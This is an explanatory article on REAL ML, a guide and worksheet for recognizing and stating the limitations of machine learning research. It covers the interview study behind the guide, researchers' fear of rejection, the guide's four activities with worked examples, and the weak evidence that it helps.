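# REAL ML: Jessie J. Smith and colleagues' guide to stating the limitations of machine learning research

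## What is a limitation, and why did the authors think machine learning needed help with stating them?

REAL ML, short for "Recognizing, Exploring, and Articulating Limitations in Machine Learning", is a written guide with a worksheet. It helps machine learning researchers find the limitations of a paper they are writing and put them into words. Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn patterns from data. Smith, Amershi and colleagues (2022) presented *REAL ML* at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), held in Seoul from June 21 to 24, 2022. Jessie J. Smith was a doctoral student at the University of Colorado Boulder and did most of the work as an intern at Microsoft. According to the university's profile *Jessie J. Smith*, she interned with the company's FATE team, which studies fairness, accountability, transparency and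 ethics in AI. The other four authors, Saleema Amershi, Solon Barocas, Hanna Wallach and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, were full-time employees of Microsoft Research.

### What counts as a limitation

Smith and colleagues define a limitation as a drawback in the design or execution of research that may affect its findings and claims. Suppose a team trains a program to spot pneumonia in chest X-rays, all from one hospital, and reports that it classifies 94% of them correctly. Using X-rays from only one hospital is a limitation because the program may do worse at a hospital with different scanners or patients. It doesn't necessarily reflect carelessness, since the team may have had access to only that hospital's records. Smith and colleagues tell researchers that no research is ever free of limitations.

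The definition depends on validity, which is how well the evidence supports a claim. Internal validity concerns whether the results hold for the setting that was studied. If some patients' X-rays were in both the training data and the test data, the 94% figure would be unreliable even for that one hospital. External validity concerns whether the results hold in other settings, which is uncertain when the data come from a single hospital.

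A limitation affects whether a result, such as the X-ray team's 94%, is right or how far it applies. Smith and colleagues distinguish limitations from two other matters that researchers often discuss near the end of a paper. Research ethics deals with harm to human subjects during the research. The X-ray team would have an ethical problem if it released scans that someone could use to identify the patients. Broader impacts are the consequences for society that may follow from the findings, such as insurers using the program to turn down applicants. Either problem could arise even if the 94% were exactly right everywhere.

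Smith and colleagues give four reasons for disclosing limitations, which they describe as beliefs shared in fields that already expect disclosure. Authors who have to state limitations describe their work more precisely, which makes it easier to reproduce. Readers are less likely to take a result for more than it is. The remaining claims become more credible, and other researchers learn which gaps to work on next. These are arguments rather than measured effects, though there is a fairly concrete reason to think disclosure helps readers interpret results. Puhan, Akl and colleagues (2012), in *Discussing study limitations in reports of biomedical studies*, note that authors are often best placed to judge which way an error pushes a result. Measurement error that affects every group in a study equally usually makes an effect look smaller than it is, whereas other errors can exaggerate it or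 push it in a direction that is hard to predict. A reader who learns only that the measurements were imperfect cannot tell which of these happened.

### How other fields handle them

Other fields offered machine learning a mixed example. Some biomedical venues require authors to state limitations in the abstract, and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* tells authors to address them in the discussion section. But *Limitations are not properly acknowledged in the scientific literature*, by Ioannidis, reports that only one of the 25 top-cited scientific journals in 2007 encouraged a discussion of limitations in its instructions or editorial policies. The journals more typically encouraged importance, novelty and lack of error. Ioannidis also searched the text of 400 articles from 2005, the first 50 from each of eight journals. Only 67 of them, or 17%, used any word for a limitation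 in reference to their own work, and five had a separate section on limitations, while 72% used words with the root "importan".

Smith and colleagues call this a recent study, although it was 15 years old when they published. A word search also misses many statements of limitations. *Frequency of limitations statements in original research articles*, a plan to count them in three leading American medical journals, lists ten common forms, at least four of which don't use the word "limitation". People who read the articles find more. Puhan and colleagues report a study in which two reviewers read the abstracts and discussion sections of 300 medical papers and found that 73% acknowledged limitations. Few of those papers discussed how the limitations could have changed the interpretation of the results.

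Brutus, Aguinis and Wassmer's *Self-Reported Limitations and Future Directions in Scholarly Reports* examined 1,276 empirical articles from five leading management journals. The share that reported at least one limitation rose from 44.6% in 1982 to 82.9% in 2007. So by the time Smith's team began work, researchers in at least some fields routinely named limitations, but at least in medicine they explained much less often how those limitations affected the findings.

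The usual explanation for why authors say little about limitations is that they fear rejection. Brutus and colleagues argue that low acceptance rates, in a system that rewards publication, give authors clear motives for keeping quiet. Puhan and colleagues suspect that many authors perceive a "transparency threshold", beyond which more candor lowers a paper's chances, perhaps to zero. Neither group asked authors whether this was so. Puhan and colleagues drew on their own experience as authors and editors for their commentary. Brutus and colleagues reasoned from incentives, with some indirect support from an earlier survey. In that survey, a high proportion of business school academics knew of a colleague who had withheld methodological details or reported data selectively. The machine learning researchers whom Smith's team interviewed did say they feared rejection.

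Researchers who fear that admitting limitations will get their paper rejected may be partly mistaken. Ross and Bibler Zaidi (2019), in *Limited by our limitations*, point to evidence from medical education that one of the top reasons reviewers give for recommending a paper is that its interpretation takes its limitations into account. They conclude that a well-framed account can raise the chance of acceptance. Reviewers' stated reasons may differ from what sways them, though, and an author with a paper under review has little incentive to test whether disclosing limitations helps.

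Worry about reviewers also affects how authors write about the limitations they do disclose. *The art of limitations* (Lingard, 2015), a short column on writing, described three styles. Smith and colleagues take them from a later book chapter by Lorelei Lingard and Christopher Watling. Here is how the X-ray team might sound in each.

In the *confessional* style, the writer asks for forgiveness: "Unfortunately, limited funds restricted us to a single hospital, and our sample was small." The reader learns that the study has flaws, but not how they affect the 94% figure. Lingard traces this style to the assumption that reviewers will reward authors for spotting their own mistakes.

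In the *dismissal*, the writer admits a problem and then immediately plays it down: "Although our X-rays came from one hospital, its patients are varied, and we are confident that the program will work well elsewhere." The writer gives no evidence for this confidence. Lingard thinks authors learn to write this way after reviewers have rejected papers over the limitations they stated.

In the *reflection*, the writer explains where the uncertainty comes from and what it means for anyone using the result: "All our X-rays came from one hospital with one make of scanner. The program may have learned features of that scanner's images as well as signs of pneumonia, so hospitals with other equipment should test it on their own X-rays before relying on our figure." Lingard recommends this style but concedes that it takes more space and may help reviewers who are looking for reasons to reject the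 paper. Smith and colleagues agree that it is the ideal and say the other two styles are common in practice. Lingard's column contains no counts, but that impression fits the finding that few medical authors discuss the effect of their limitations.

To help researchers move from merely admitting a limitation to reflecting on it, Smith and colleagues drew on four steps that Ross and Bibler Zaidi propose for medical papers. The steps could be applied, for example, to a survey in which trainee doctors report how often they wash their hands.

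1. *Describe the limitation and where it arose*, whether in the design of the study, the collection of data, the analysis or the results. Here it arose in data collection: the trainees reported on themselves, and people tend to give answers that make them look good.
2. *Explain what it implies*, including its likely size and the kind of validity at stake. The survey probably overstates hand-washing, which threatens internal validity.
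3. *Set out the alternatives* and why the researchers did not take them. Observers could have watched the trainees, but people who know that someone is watching often change their behavior.
4. *Describe what the researchers did to reduce the problem*. They might have worded the questions neutrally and let trainees fill in the form alone.

Ross and Bibler Zaidi complain that authors too often stop after naming a limitation. They also advise leaving out stock limitations that apply to most studies and keeping to those that matter for the problem at hand. Many of their examples concern how human participants behave, such as who volunteers for a study and how people answer questions. A typical machine learning paper has other weak points, such as the choice of dataset, the measure of success and the mathematical assumptions, so the four steps needed some adapting before machine learning researchers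 could use them.

### Machine learning in early 2022

Machine learning researchers already had standard forms for documenting datasets ("datasheets") and trained models ("model cards"), as well as exercises for thinking about a system's effects on society. Smith and colleagues wanted something that covered every part of a study and focused on the limits of its claims. They also thought the field's habits discouraged researchers from being open about those limits.

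One such habit was relying on benchmarks, standard tests that researchers use to compare their systems' scores. Smith and colleagues write that benchmarks can emphasize outcomes at the expense of scientific inquiry, citing a review by Thomas Liao and others that cataloged threats to validity from 107 surveys of machine learning research. A paper with the best score has a notable result to report even if nobody understands what produced it. Conferences also preferred positive results to negative ones, so researchers seldom discussed failures openly.

 

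The field also valued generalizability, the extent to which results hold in contexts other than the one studied. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues took 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and marked every sentence that presented some quality as desirable. Generalization appeared in 89% of the papers, second only to performance at 96%, though these figures don't show whether the praise was deserved. Other areas of computer science value generalizability too. Three researchers read 100 abstracts for *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) and counted it among ten popular values. A limitation very often states where a result stops holding, so an author who writes one down claims less of the generalizability that the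 field admires. Smith and colleagues suggest that this may tempt researchers to overstate their claims.

In 2020, organizers of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NeurIPS), one of the field's leading meetings, required every submission to include a statement of its potential broader impact, both positive and negative. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, describe the official guidance as sparse. About 9% of submissions had no statement, and most had one of about 100 words.

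The broader impact requirement concerned society rather than validity, but some authors used the space to state limitations. In one of the 300 statements that Nanayakkara and colleagues analyzed, the two authors warned that their algorithms' theoretical guarantees depended on certain assumptions being correct. That is a limitation by Smith and colleagues' definition, and its appearance under "broader impact" suggests that researchers separated limitations from broader impacts only loosely.

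The next year's organizers replaced the separate statement with a checklist, which NeurIPS (2021) described as consolidating the 2020 effort. Wortman Vaughan was one of the four program chairs who announced it. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explain that authors' feedback showed they wanted more guidance and flexibility. One of the questions was "Did you describe the limitations of your work?" To address the fear of rejection directly, the chairs let authors answer "no" without risking rejection on that ground and promised to tell reviewers to reward candor about limitations rather than punish it. Still, authors could answer "yes" after writing a single weak sentence, and they did not have to publish their answers even if their paper was accepted.

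Smith and colleagues judged that disclosing limitations was still uncommon in machine learning. They knew of no major venue in the field that required a limitations section, but within months EMNLP, a leading conference on natural language processing, made one mandatory. They partly blamed the field's norms, which they thought only the community as a whole could change. They also blamed a lack of guidance and training, and designed REAL ML to supply some.

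## How was the study run, and what did researchers say?

To find out what guidance researchers needed, Smith and colleagues asked them about their experience of writing up limitations and watched them try out drafts of REAL ML. The study had four research questions: what limitations of machine learning research are, including their types and how they arise; what makes them hard to recognize; what makes them hard to explore and describe; and what practical support would help. Thirty people took part, in three stages.

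### The three stages

The team began with a prototype of three lists, which they tried on their own papers and on colleagues. They then advertised for participants on Twitter, and 100 researchers filled in the recruitment form. For the first stage, the team considered only those who had both written and reviewed at least one peer-reviewed machine learning paper. They grouped them by years of experience and location, then drew a fixed number at random from each group, for a total of 20.

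Each of the 20 researchers sent in a publicly available paper of their own, which the interviewer read beforehand. The video interviews lasted 45 to 55 minutes on average. The interviewer first asked about the researcher's past experience and how they defined a limitation. The researcher then used the latest version of the guide to look for limitations in their paper, as if the paper had not yet come out. Because the definitions came first, the guide could not have suggested them. Several papers already mentioned limitations, so the interviewer encouraged those researchers to look for new ones.

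The team revised the guide as participants pointed out problems and needs. At first it had no written prompts, and the interviewer explained at length how to use it. As the team added prompts, the interviewer explained less, and later participants worked through the guide by themselves while thinking aloud. Only three of the 20 participants used it without guidance. The interviews covered six versions of the guide, so early and late participants saw different versions and got different amounts of help.

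In the second stage, the team interviewed six people who knew machine learning but were experts in neighboring fields, such as psychology, social science, research ethics and human-computer interaction. All six worked in the United States and had more than ten years' experience. The team hoped they would notice habits that machine learning researchers took for granted. Some had filled in the recruitment form, and the team recruited the others through convenience sampling, which means choosing people who are easy to reach. They commented on the guide rather than applying it to a paper.

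In the third stage, four more machine learning researchers used a near-final version of the guide on papers they were preparing to submit, without help from the team. They answered an online survey and shared their worksheets and limitations sections. Because unpublished work is sensitive, the team invited only people from their own institutions and their immediate collaborators. The survey led to very few changes.

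The team analyzed the responses using open coding, in which researchers label passages with categories they develop from the material. They started with broad categories, such as general challenges and types of limitations, and went through all the responses again after the last interview to settle on final themes, one of which was fear of paper rejection. They judged that they had heard enough to establish the themes before the first stage ended, because later interviews added relatively little.

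That suggests that more interviews with similar volunteers would have turned up few new difficulties. It is weaker evidence about researchers who would never answer such an advertisement. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the people who signed up may already have been more likely to use a tool like REAL ML. Drawing names at random from the volunteers doesn't solve this. The bias could run in either direction. Volunteers who care about limitations probably disclose more of them than their colleagues do, so the interviews would understate how much the field leaves out. But researchers who find limitations hard to write about may have been keener to take part, which would make the difficulties look more common than they are.

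The 20 participants were not a representative sample of machine learning researchers. Thirteen worked in the United States, and only two had more than ten years' experience. Eleven listed natural language processing among their areas, and one was a learning theorist, someone who proves mathematical results about what programs can learn. A study like this can show that a difficulty exists and how researchers describe it, but not what share of the field has it.

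### Part of all research, or a sign of bad research?

Participants disagreed about what a limitation is. Many thought all research has limitations, however rigorous. P3 (Smith and colleagues identify participants only by number) described a limitation as something that "might cause us to put an asterisk on our conclusion". P25, an expert in social science methods, defined it as "anything that isn't perfect" and called that definition extreme but fitting.

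P22, the learning theorist, said more exactly that a limitation is "when the assumptions are removed, your stuff doesn't work anymore". For example, a theorem might guarantee that a program's errors become rarer as it sees more examples, provided that the examples are independent of one another. If they aren't, the guarantee no longer holds. A theorist can usually find such a limitation in the statement of the theorem, whereas the team with the pneumonia program has to work out what its 94% depends on. P22 also wanted authors to consider how their work might affect individuals and society, which Smith and colleagues count as broader impacts rather than limitations.

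Other participants took limitations as a sign of bad research. P19, whose fields are social science and human-computer interaction, called them "vulnerabilities" and said that stating them exposes parts of a study to criticism. Smith and colleagues report that this view was common and that people who held it were generally unenthusiastic about drawing attention to limitations. But the only one they identify is P19, who was one of the six outside experts, so it is hard to tell how many of the machine learning researchers agreed. The two views can also overlap, since a researcher can believe that every study has limitations and still expect reviewers to treat them as flaws.

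Some participants named a single type of limitation instead of defining limitations in general. Before seeing the guide, many described limitations as a lack of either generalizability or robustness, which is roughly how well a system copes when its inputs or conditions change. P26, an expert in AI ethics and governance, said that researchers often assume a computer can solve a complex social problem. Neither term covers this mistake. For example, the pneumonia program might work perfectly in every hospital and still help few patients if the hospitals lack staff to treat them.

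Participants also disagreed about unfinished work. P23, who studies human-computer interaction, spoke of "future work" limitations, meaning things researchers did not test but could explore later. P22 said a limitations section should not be a list of things researchers could have done or want to do next. Such a list can leave readers guessing how the missing work affects the result.

### The dispute over "known unknowns"

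Many participants sorted limitations into "knowns" and "unknowns". P1's example of a known known was a rule for when to stop a procedure. P1 had tested several rules and chosen the most efficient one, knowing how much it lowered accuracy. P4's example of a known unknown was a model evaluated only on Western music. P4 knew that this limited how far the claims applied, but had not measured how the model would do on other music.

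P25 thought researchers should write about what they have not tested, making their "I don't knows" very explicit and stating the conditions under which they do and don't know something. P21, an expert in research ethics, likewise wanted papers to show what the authors know, what they don't know and what they have explored.

Several participants strongly opposed including speculative warnings in research papers. P20, whose background is in cognitive psychology and behavioral economics, compared them to health warnings. P20 said that people have told pregnant women for decades to avoid things nobody had studied, and that when researchers finally did study them, they found no risk. The warnings had caused many women needless stress. P20 feared that speculative warnings in papers could also cause harm or discourage worthwhile work.

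P20's argument works better against speculation than against plain reports of what a team did. If the pneumonia team writes "The program may be dangerous for pregnant patients" with no reason to think so, it is speculating, and P20's comparison fits. But a plain report such as "We tested the program only on X-rays from one hospital" isn't a warning to avoid anything, and without it readers might assume that the team had tested more widely. P20 also chose only warnings that turned out to be needless, although some untested risks turn out to be real.

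P25's position also has a problem, because a team could never list everything it did not test, and some readers will take "untested" to mean "unsafe". A workable compromise would be to mention an untested condition when readers would otherwise assume the claim covers it, or when there is a specific reason to expect a different result. P4's dataset meets the first criterion, since readers would assume that a claim about music in general includes non-Western music.

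Both P20 and P25 came from neighboring fields, so their disagreement doesn't show how machine learning researchers divide on the question.

### Practical obstacles

Smith and colleagues thought a guide could ease some of the difficulties participants described, but not those that came from the field's norms.

Junior researchers found it much harder than senior ones to recognize limitations. Several participants said that it can take years to learn what to look for. Few published papers discuss limitations, so beginners have to learn the skill from their advisors. A lack of confidence made recognizing limitations harder for some, who connected it with being a woman in a male-dominated field or with having English as a second language. P24, a non-native English speaker, called trying to recognize limitations a "constant struggle".

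Some junior researchers had the opposite problem and emphasized limitations too much. Advisors had told P1 and P6 that they pointed out too many limitations. The advisors may have been right that some were trivial, or they may have been passing on their own worries about reviewers.

Most participants with more than five years' experience felt confident that they could recognize limitations. Two of them said they had no difficulty with this but defined limitations only in phrases like "lack of generalizability" or "lack of robustness". Smith and colleagues therefore suggest that senior researchers might benefit from help even if they don't feel they need it. This is rather weak evidence, since someone who gives a short definition at the start of an interview may still notice many kinds of problems in an actual paper.

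After finding their limitations, researchers had to decide which ones to write about. P7 pointed out that conferences limit the number of pages, and several participants didn't know how to set priorities. They could discuss one limitation in depth or cover several briefly. P21 proposed starting with the limitations known to have the most severe impact, but severity is not always easy to judge. P23 said the machine learning researchers they had worked with kept asking for some kind of "Richter scale" to rank limitations by severity. Such a scale would be hard to build because how much a limitation matters can depend heavily on the claim being made. Having data from only one hospital is a serious limitation if the pneumonia team claims that its program works everywhere, but much less serious if it claims only that the program works at that hospital.

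Participants were also unsure where limitations belonged and how much to say about them. Some wondered whether to give them their own section or discuss them throughout the paper. P6 found it hardest to write a coherent story about them. P12 struggled to find a middle way between listing a few caveats and writing "a total philosophical paper". P4 could have written two extra pages on the dataset's failure to generalize across cultures and what this meant for society, but thought they "would probably be a waste of time for the ML research audience".

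A guide can help an author choose and organize limitations, but only a conference can raise the page limit. P4 also had plenty to say but did not think readers in the field would want it, and better writing would not solve that problem.

### Cultural obstacles

More than half of the participants raised the fear that disclosing limitations would make rejection more likely. P2, who works on robotics, thought a paper could be rejected either for mentioning too few limitations, which makes the authors look as if they don't understand their own study, or for mentioning too many, which makes the study look less rigorous. P2 disclosed only a few, even when aware of others, to avoid giving reviewers "fuel" to "trash their paper". P14 thought disclosure was important but hesitated to write a long list, because "you don't want to shoot yourself in the foot".

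P15 included three or four limitations per paper on average, partly for pragmatic reasons and partly "to not admit to too many limitations for the reviewers". Studies of published papers have found similar numbers. In *All That Glitters Isn't Gold*, ter Riet, Chesley and colleagues (2013) found a median of three in biomedical papers that acknowledged any. In *What Limits Us?*, Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026) found an average of about three different kinds in the limitations sections of recent natural language processing papers. These counts can't show how many other limitations researchers knew of and left out, a practice P2 and P15 described.

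These admissions are fairly believable, since researchers had little to gain by telling an interviewer who studied limitations that they left out some of their own. They are evidence of what researchers fear and how they respond, but Smith and colleagues did not measure whether papers that disclose more limitations are rejected more often.

Evidence from medicine supports one half of P2's double bind, the danger of saying too little. Keserlioglu, Kilicoglu and ter Riet (2019), in *Impact of peer review on discussion of study limitations*, used software to compare 446 reports of medical trials as first submitted with their published versions. The average number of sentences acknowledging limitations rose from 2.48 to 3.87. Of the 202 manuscripts that had mentioned no limitations, 63 mentioned at least one by publication. Reviewers and editors apparently wanted more disclosure than authors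 had offered. However, every paper in the comparison was eventually published, so it can't show whether other papers were rejected for admitting limitations. The journals also accepted roughly half of their submissions, so their authors may have had less to fear from disclosure than authors at a more selective conference.

Machine learning authors can't easily tell from their own rejections whether candor counts against them, because chance plays a large part in which papers are accepted. *PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) cites experiments at NeurIPS in which two committees judged the same papers separately. One committee would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

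The NeurIPS checklist still addressed the fear of rejection in 2024. That year's version, reproduced in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), repeats the organizers' promise about instructing reviewers and warns that it might be worse if reviewers discovered a limitation the paper did not mention.

Researchers had reasons besides fear of reviewers for leaving out limitations. P11, who works on adversarial attacks, considered some limitations important because of their possible harm to society, but left them out "because societal impacts aren't mentioned in other ML research papers". Most NeurIPS submissions in 2020 did carry a short statement about society, so the remark is better evidence of what P11 felt able to write than of what other papers contained. The 20 computer science researchers interviewed for *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and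 colleagues, 2023) reported something similar. They generally saw unintended consequences as important but rarely considered them in practice, mainly because they lacked a formal process and worked in an academic culture that puts fast progress and publication first. A guide could supply the process, but it would not relieve the pressure to publish.

Expectations also differ between conferences. P2 said reviewers at robotics venues care more about practicality than about novelty or theory, which may not be true elsewhere in machine learning. If so, the limitation that a robot works only in a tidy laboratory is more damaging at a robotics conference than at one where reviewers care more about new methods. P5 said researchers learn what particular conferences are looking for as they go through the process.

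Several participants admitted that reviewers' preference for general results had led them to play down or omit limitations. P16 said that because the field values generalizable work more, researchers want to overemphasize how general theirs is, "even if it isn't necessarily true". REAL ML could help P16 work out how far a result extends, but a reviewer could still prefer a rival paper that claims more.

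## How does the guide work, and is there evidence that it helps?

Smith and colleagues offer REAL ML free online, with the guide as a PDF and the worksheet as an editable Word document. They recommend that researchers fill in the worksheet while working through the guide's four activities. The suggested times add up to 70 minutes, plus 10 minutes for each limitation, so a researcher with four limitations would need just under two hours.

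### The four activities

In the first activity (15 minutes), researchers learn about the sources and types of limitations. A source is the cause of a limitation, and Smith and colleagues distinguish three. For the team with the pneumonia program, a privacy law that stops a second hospital from sharing its X-rays would be an *unavoidable constraint*. A scanner that broke down halfway through data collection would be an *unforeseen challenge*. Leaving out blurred X-rays would be a *decision by the researchers*.

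Smith and colleagues list nine points in a project at which researchers make decisions that can lead to limitations. The pneumonia team, for example, had to decide what counted as pneumonia, which patients to include and whose diagnosis to trust before it trained a model, and later it had to choose a score to report.

Knowing the source of a limitation helps readers judge whether the next team could do better. If a law kept the researchers to one hospital, other teams in the same country will probably face the same problem. But if they used one hospital because asking a second would have taken months, a team with more time could fix the problem.

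The type describes what is wrong. There are seven, which the table below explains using the pneumonia program.

| Type | What to ask | A possible limitation of the pneumonia program |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Do the data and measures capture what the claim is about? | The "correct" answers came from hurried notes that sometimes recorded the wrong diagnosis. |
| Generalizability | Would the result hold in other contexts? | All the X-rays came from one hospital. |
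| Robustness | Would the result survive small changes in inputs or assumptions? | Accuracy drops when an X-ray is slightly blurred. |
| Reproducibility | Could another team repeat the work and get the same result? | The hospital won't let anyone else see the X-rays. |
| Resource requirements | What does the method need in computing power, data, labor or money? | The program needs computers that small clinics can't afford. |
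| Value tensions | Does pursuing one aim get in the way of another? | Catching more cases of pneumonia means more false alarms. |
| Vulnerability to mistakes and misuse | What happens when the system errs or someone uses it wrongly? | A busy doctor may accept a wrong answer without checking it. |

In the second activity (30 minutes), researchers review their own study for limitations. They then explore each limitation for about 10 minutes and spend the last 25 minutes putting the results into words.

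### A worked example

In one of the worksheet's examples, crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) label comments as toxic or not, and a program learns from their labels to recognize toxic comments. The worksheet has five columns and a row for each limitation. The entries below illustrate how a team could think through such a case.

| Question | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| What is the limitation? | Crowd workers labeled the comments without a detailed definition of "toxic". |
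| What caused it? | Our own decision. Crowd workers cost less than specialists, and we did not write guidelines for them. |
| What type is it? | Fidelity. The labels record what these workers found toxic, which may differ from what the people under attack would find toxic. |
| How does it affect our claims? | Our score shows how often the program agrees with the workers. The program may miss insults they did not recognize or flag harmless slang. |
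| What could reduce it? | A written definition with examples, and a sample of comments labeled by people from the groups that the comments target. |

The effect on the claims takes the most thought. Suppose the program agrees with the workers on 900 of 1,000 test comments, so the team reports a score of 90%, but the workers mislabeled 50 comments. The program is right about 850 comments if it makes the same 50 mistakes, and about 950 if it disagrees with the workers on all 50, so its true score could be anywhere from 85% to 95%. The lower end is more likely if the program learned from workers who made the same kinds of mistakes, but the team can't be sure without relabeling some comments.

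Even this calculation assumes that every comment has a correct label, and people disagree about what toxicity is. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with REAL ML, argues that researchers should define such a concept explicitly before deciding how to measure it. It gives the example of two widely used tests of whether language models produce stereotypes. Both used crowd workers but gave them only a general definition of a stereotype, so the workers had to rely on their own ideas. They could disagree, for instance, about whether a factually true generalization counts as a stereotype.

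Wallach and colleagues also show that choosing different labelers solves only part of the problem. In their example of measuring text that demeans social groups, experts in language and society may be better at spotting linguistic patterns, while members of the groups have relevant experience. Crowd workers are probably the cheapest but may need more training. A team that can't afford the ideal labelers can still write guidelines with examples and counterexamples and test them first.

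From the entries in the table, the toxicity team might write a paragraph like this one, which is an illustration and does not come from the guide:

> Crowd workers labeled our comments without a detailed definition of toxicity. We chose them because they cost less than specialists. Our score of 90% therefore measures agreement with these workers, and the program may repeat their mistakes, for example by flagging harmless slang. We did not measure how often this happens. Anyone who plans to remove comments automatically should first ask people from the affected groups to label a sample, and compare their labels with the program's.

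The paragraph is only five sentences long, but a reader learns what the 90% means and what to check before using the program.

### Advice on writing

The guide also contains writing tips on four worries that came up in the interviews: speculation, page limits, rejection and broader impacts.

In its paragraph, the toxicity team avoids *speculation* by saying that harmless slang might be flagged by mistake and that the team did not measure how often this happens.

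Page limits leave less room to discuss limitations. NeurIPS allows nine pages for a paper submitted in 2026. References, the checklist and technical appendices don't count toward the nine, but the organizers tell authors to think of an appendix as optional reading. A limitation that changes the meaning of the main result therefore belongs in the main text, even if minor ones go in an appendix.

Authors worried about *rejection* can take some comfort from the 2026 NeurIPS reviewer guidelines for papers on evaluations and datasets. These still tell reviewers to reward openness about limitations, though reviewers may not follow them.

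The NeurIPS checklist has a separate question on *broader impacts*, and NeurIPS sensibly limits which harms authors have to consider. Authors who improve the quality of AI-generated images might mention fake pictures used for disinformation, because the path to harm is direct. But if they find a faster general method of training neural networks, they don't have to mention that it could also speed up the training of programs that make fake pictures.

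### Why the guide took this form

The first prototype had nine types of limitations, six decision points at which to look for their causes, and four prompts. The final version has seven types and nine decision points.

This fits with what Smith and colleagues saw in the interviews, where participants *anchored* on the examples in front of them, looking mainly for limitations that resembled those on the list. The team therefore put sources of limitations before types. A researcher who starts with "generalizability" may write only that the results might not generalize, while recalling the decisions made during the project is more likely to produce something specific, such as the exclusion of blurred X-rays. The change probably reduces anchoring without removing it, since the guide still includes lists and examples.

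Smith and colleagues also came to put less emphasis on mitigation, or reducing a limitation. Ross and Bibler Zaidi made mitigation the last of their four steps, but a researcher with a finished study often can't do much about its limitations. Pressing researchers for a remedy may also encourage the dismissive style that Lingard criticizes.

Smith and colleagues let users judge which limitations are severe rather than providing the severity scale that some researchers wanted. This gives the least help to beginners, who have the most trouble telling serious limitations from trivial ones. It also lets an author who is afraid of reviewers decide that the most damaging limitation isn't severe.

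The team designed REAL ML for use after the research is done. They call this *reflection on action*, as opposed to *reflection in action*, which happens during the work. The philosopher Donald Schön introduced both terms in his writing on how professionals learn. The advantage of waiting until the end is that researchers then know which unforeseen challenges arose and what they intend to claim.

Some participants wanted a tool for earlier stages of research, with good reason. Before collecting data, the toxicity team could have defined "toxic" in an afternoon. Afterward, it would have to pay for new labels or accept a narrower claim. But such a tool would help researchers do better studies, whereas REAL ML helps them describe the studies they have done. Researchers could do some of both by noting their decisions and setbacks in the worksheet as they go and completing it before they submit.

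### Are cost and misuse really limitations?

Two of the seven types fit awkwardly with Smith and colleagues' definition, which ties limitations to a study's findings and claims. A program may need expensive computers, or be open to misuse by criminals, and still be exactly as accurate as reported. For example, a program that makes fake videos is dangerous because the videos are convincing.

A narrower list would leave these types out. *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research* (2025), which tests whether language models can find weaknesses in AI papers, sorts limitations partly by what they threaten. For example, poor experimental design makes results less reliable and harder to reproduce, while poor analysis weakens the conclusions. Such a list keeps authors focused on whether the evidence supports the claim. If misuse counts as a limitation, authors could fill the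 section with remarks about society and never mention flaws in their test data.

One reason for the wider list is that machine learning researchers seldom claim only that a program got a certain score. They usually suggest that the method is useful, and often that it is efficient. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) notes that efficiency was among the most common values that Birhane and colleagues found in highly cited papers. If the pneumonia team claims that its program will help small clinics, the price of the computers is directly relevant to that claim. NeurIPS similarly tells authors, in its 2026 checklist, to discuss computational efficiency under limitations.

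Counting misuse as a limitation is harder to defend. The best argument comes from *consequential validity*, an idea that Wallach and colleagues adopt from educational and psychological testing. It holds that a measurement's validity depends partly on its consequences. Suppose a website uses the toxicity program's scores to delete comments, including some in which people describe abuse they have suffered. On this view, that harm is a reason to doubt that the scores are a valid measure of toxicity for this purpose. But Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that consequential validity has a very different focus from the other kinds of validity they list. It also concerns measurements, and many research results aren't measurements of people or their behavior.

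NeurIPS's question about broader impacts separates harms that occur when a technology works as intended, harms that occur when it gives incorrect results, and harms from misuse. Incorrect results are relevant to validity, so the "mistakes" half of "mistakes and misuse" belongs on the list. Misuse belongs there when it makes a claim false. If the toxicity team claims that its program catches 90% of toxic comments, and users can defeat it by misspelling insults, the claim becomes false once they learn the trick. A government that uses the same program to find and punish its critics does something much worse, but the claim is still true, so this misuse is a broader impact.

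Authors can decide whether a drawback is a limitation by asking whether knowing about it would lead a reader to trust a claim less or apply it less widely. Other drawbacks may still belong in the paper under broader impacts. The boundary isn't always clear, and NeurIPS lists privacy and fairness under both headings.

### The evidence that it helps

The only direct test of the guide was a survey at the end of the study. All four respondents agreed or strongly agreed that they felt better prepared to write about their limitations.

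Smith and colleagues also asked in the survey whether the guide had made researchers more willing to disclose limitations and whether it had helped them find new ones. They mention greater willingness in their introduction but give no tallies for either question. These results are arguably the more important ones. Fear of rejection was one of the main obstacles to disclosure that came up in the interviews, and a guide that only helped researchers describe limitations they already knew about would serve just part of its purpose.

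Four favorable answers are weak evidence even about how users feel. If only half of all users felt better prepared, four chosen at random would still all say so about 6% of the time. These four were also the team's colleagues and collaborators, who may have wanted to be encouraging. There was no comparison group, so it is possible that anyone who spent two hours thinking about a paper's weaknesses would feel better prepared, even without a guide.

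The 20 interviews with machine learning researchers were useful for improving the guide, but they add little evidence that it works. Most participants had the interviewer's help, and the interviews were shorter than the four activities take at the suggested pace.

Most tools of this kind have similarly little evidence that they help. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37 publications about 27 tools meant to help developers with ethical issues, not including REAL ML. Most evaluations tested *usability*, or how easily people could use a tool. Only four publications directly discussed claims about *effectiveness*, or whether using the tool brought about the change its designers wanted. A researcher could find REAL ML's worksheet clear and still submit the same limitations section as before.

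Berman and colleagues also found that evaluations tended to involve one person using a tool alone, although people usually develop AI systems in teams. This matters for REAL ML because most papers have several authors. A doctoral student might use the worksheet to find six limitations, and an advisor might then cut four of them.

Larger studies of writing aids are possible. For *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024), researchers gave NeurIPS authors an AI assistant that checked their answers to the conference's checklist, and collected 78 survey responses from users. That is far more than four, but a survey of users' opinions can't show whether their papers improved.

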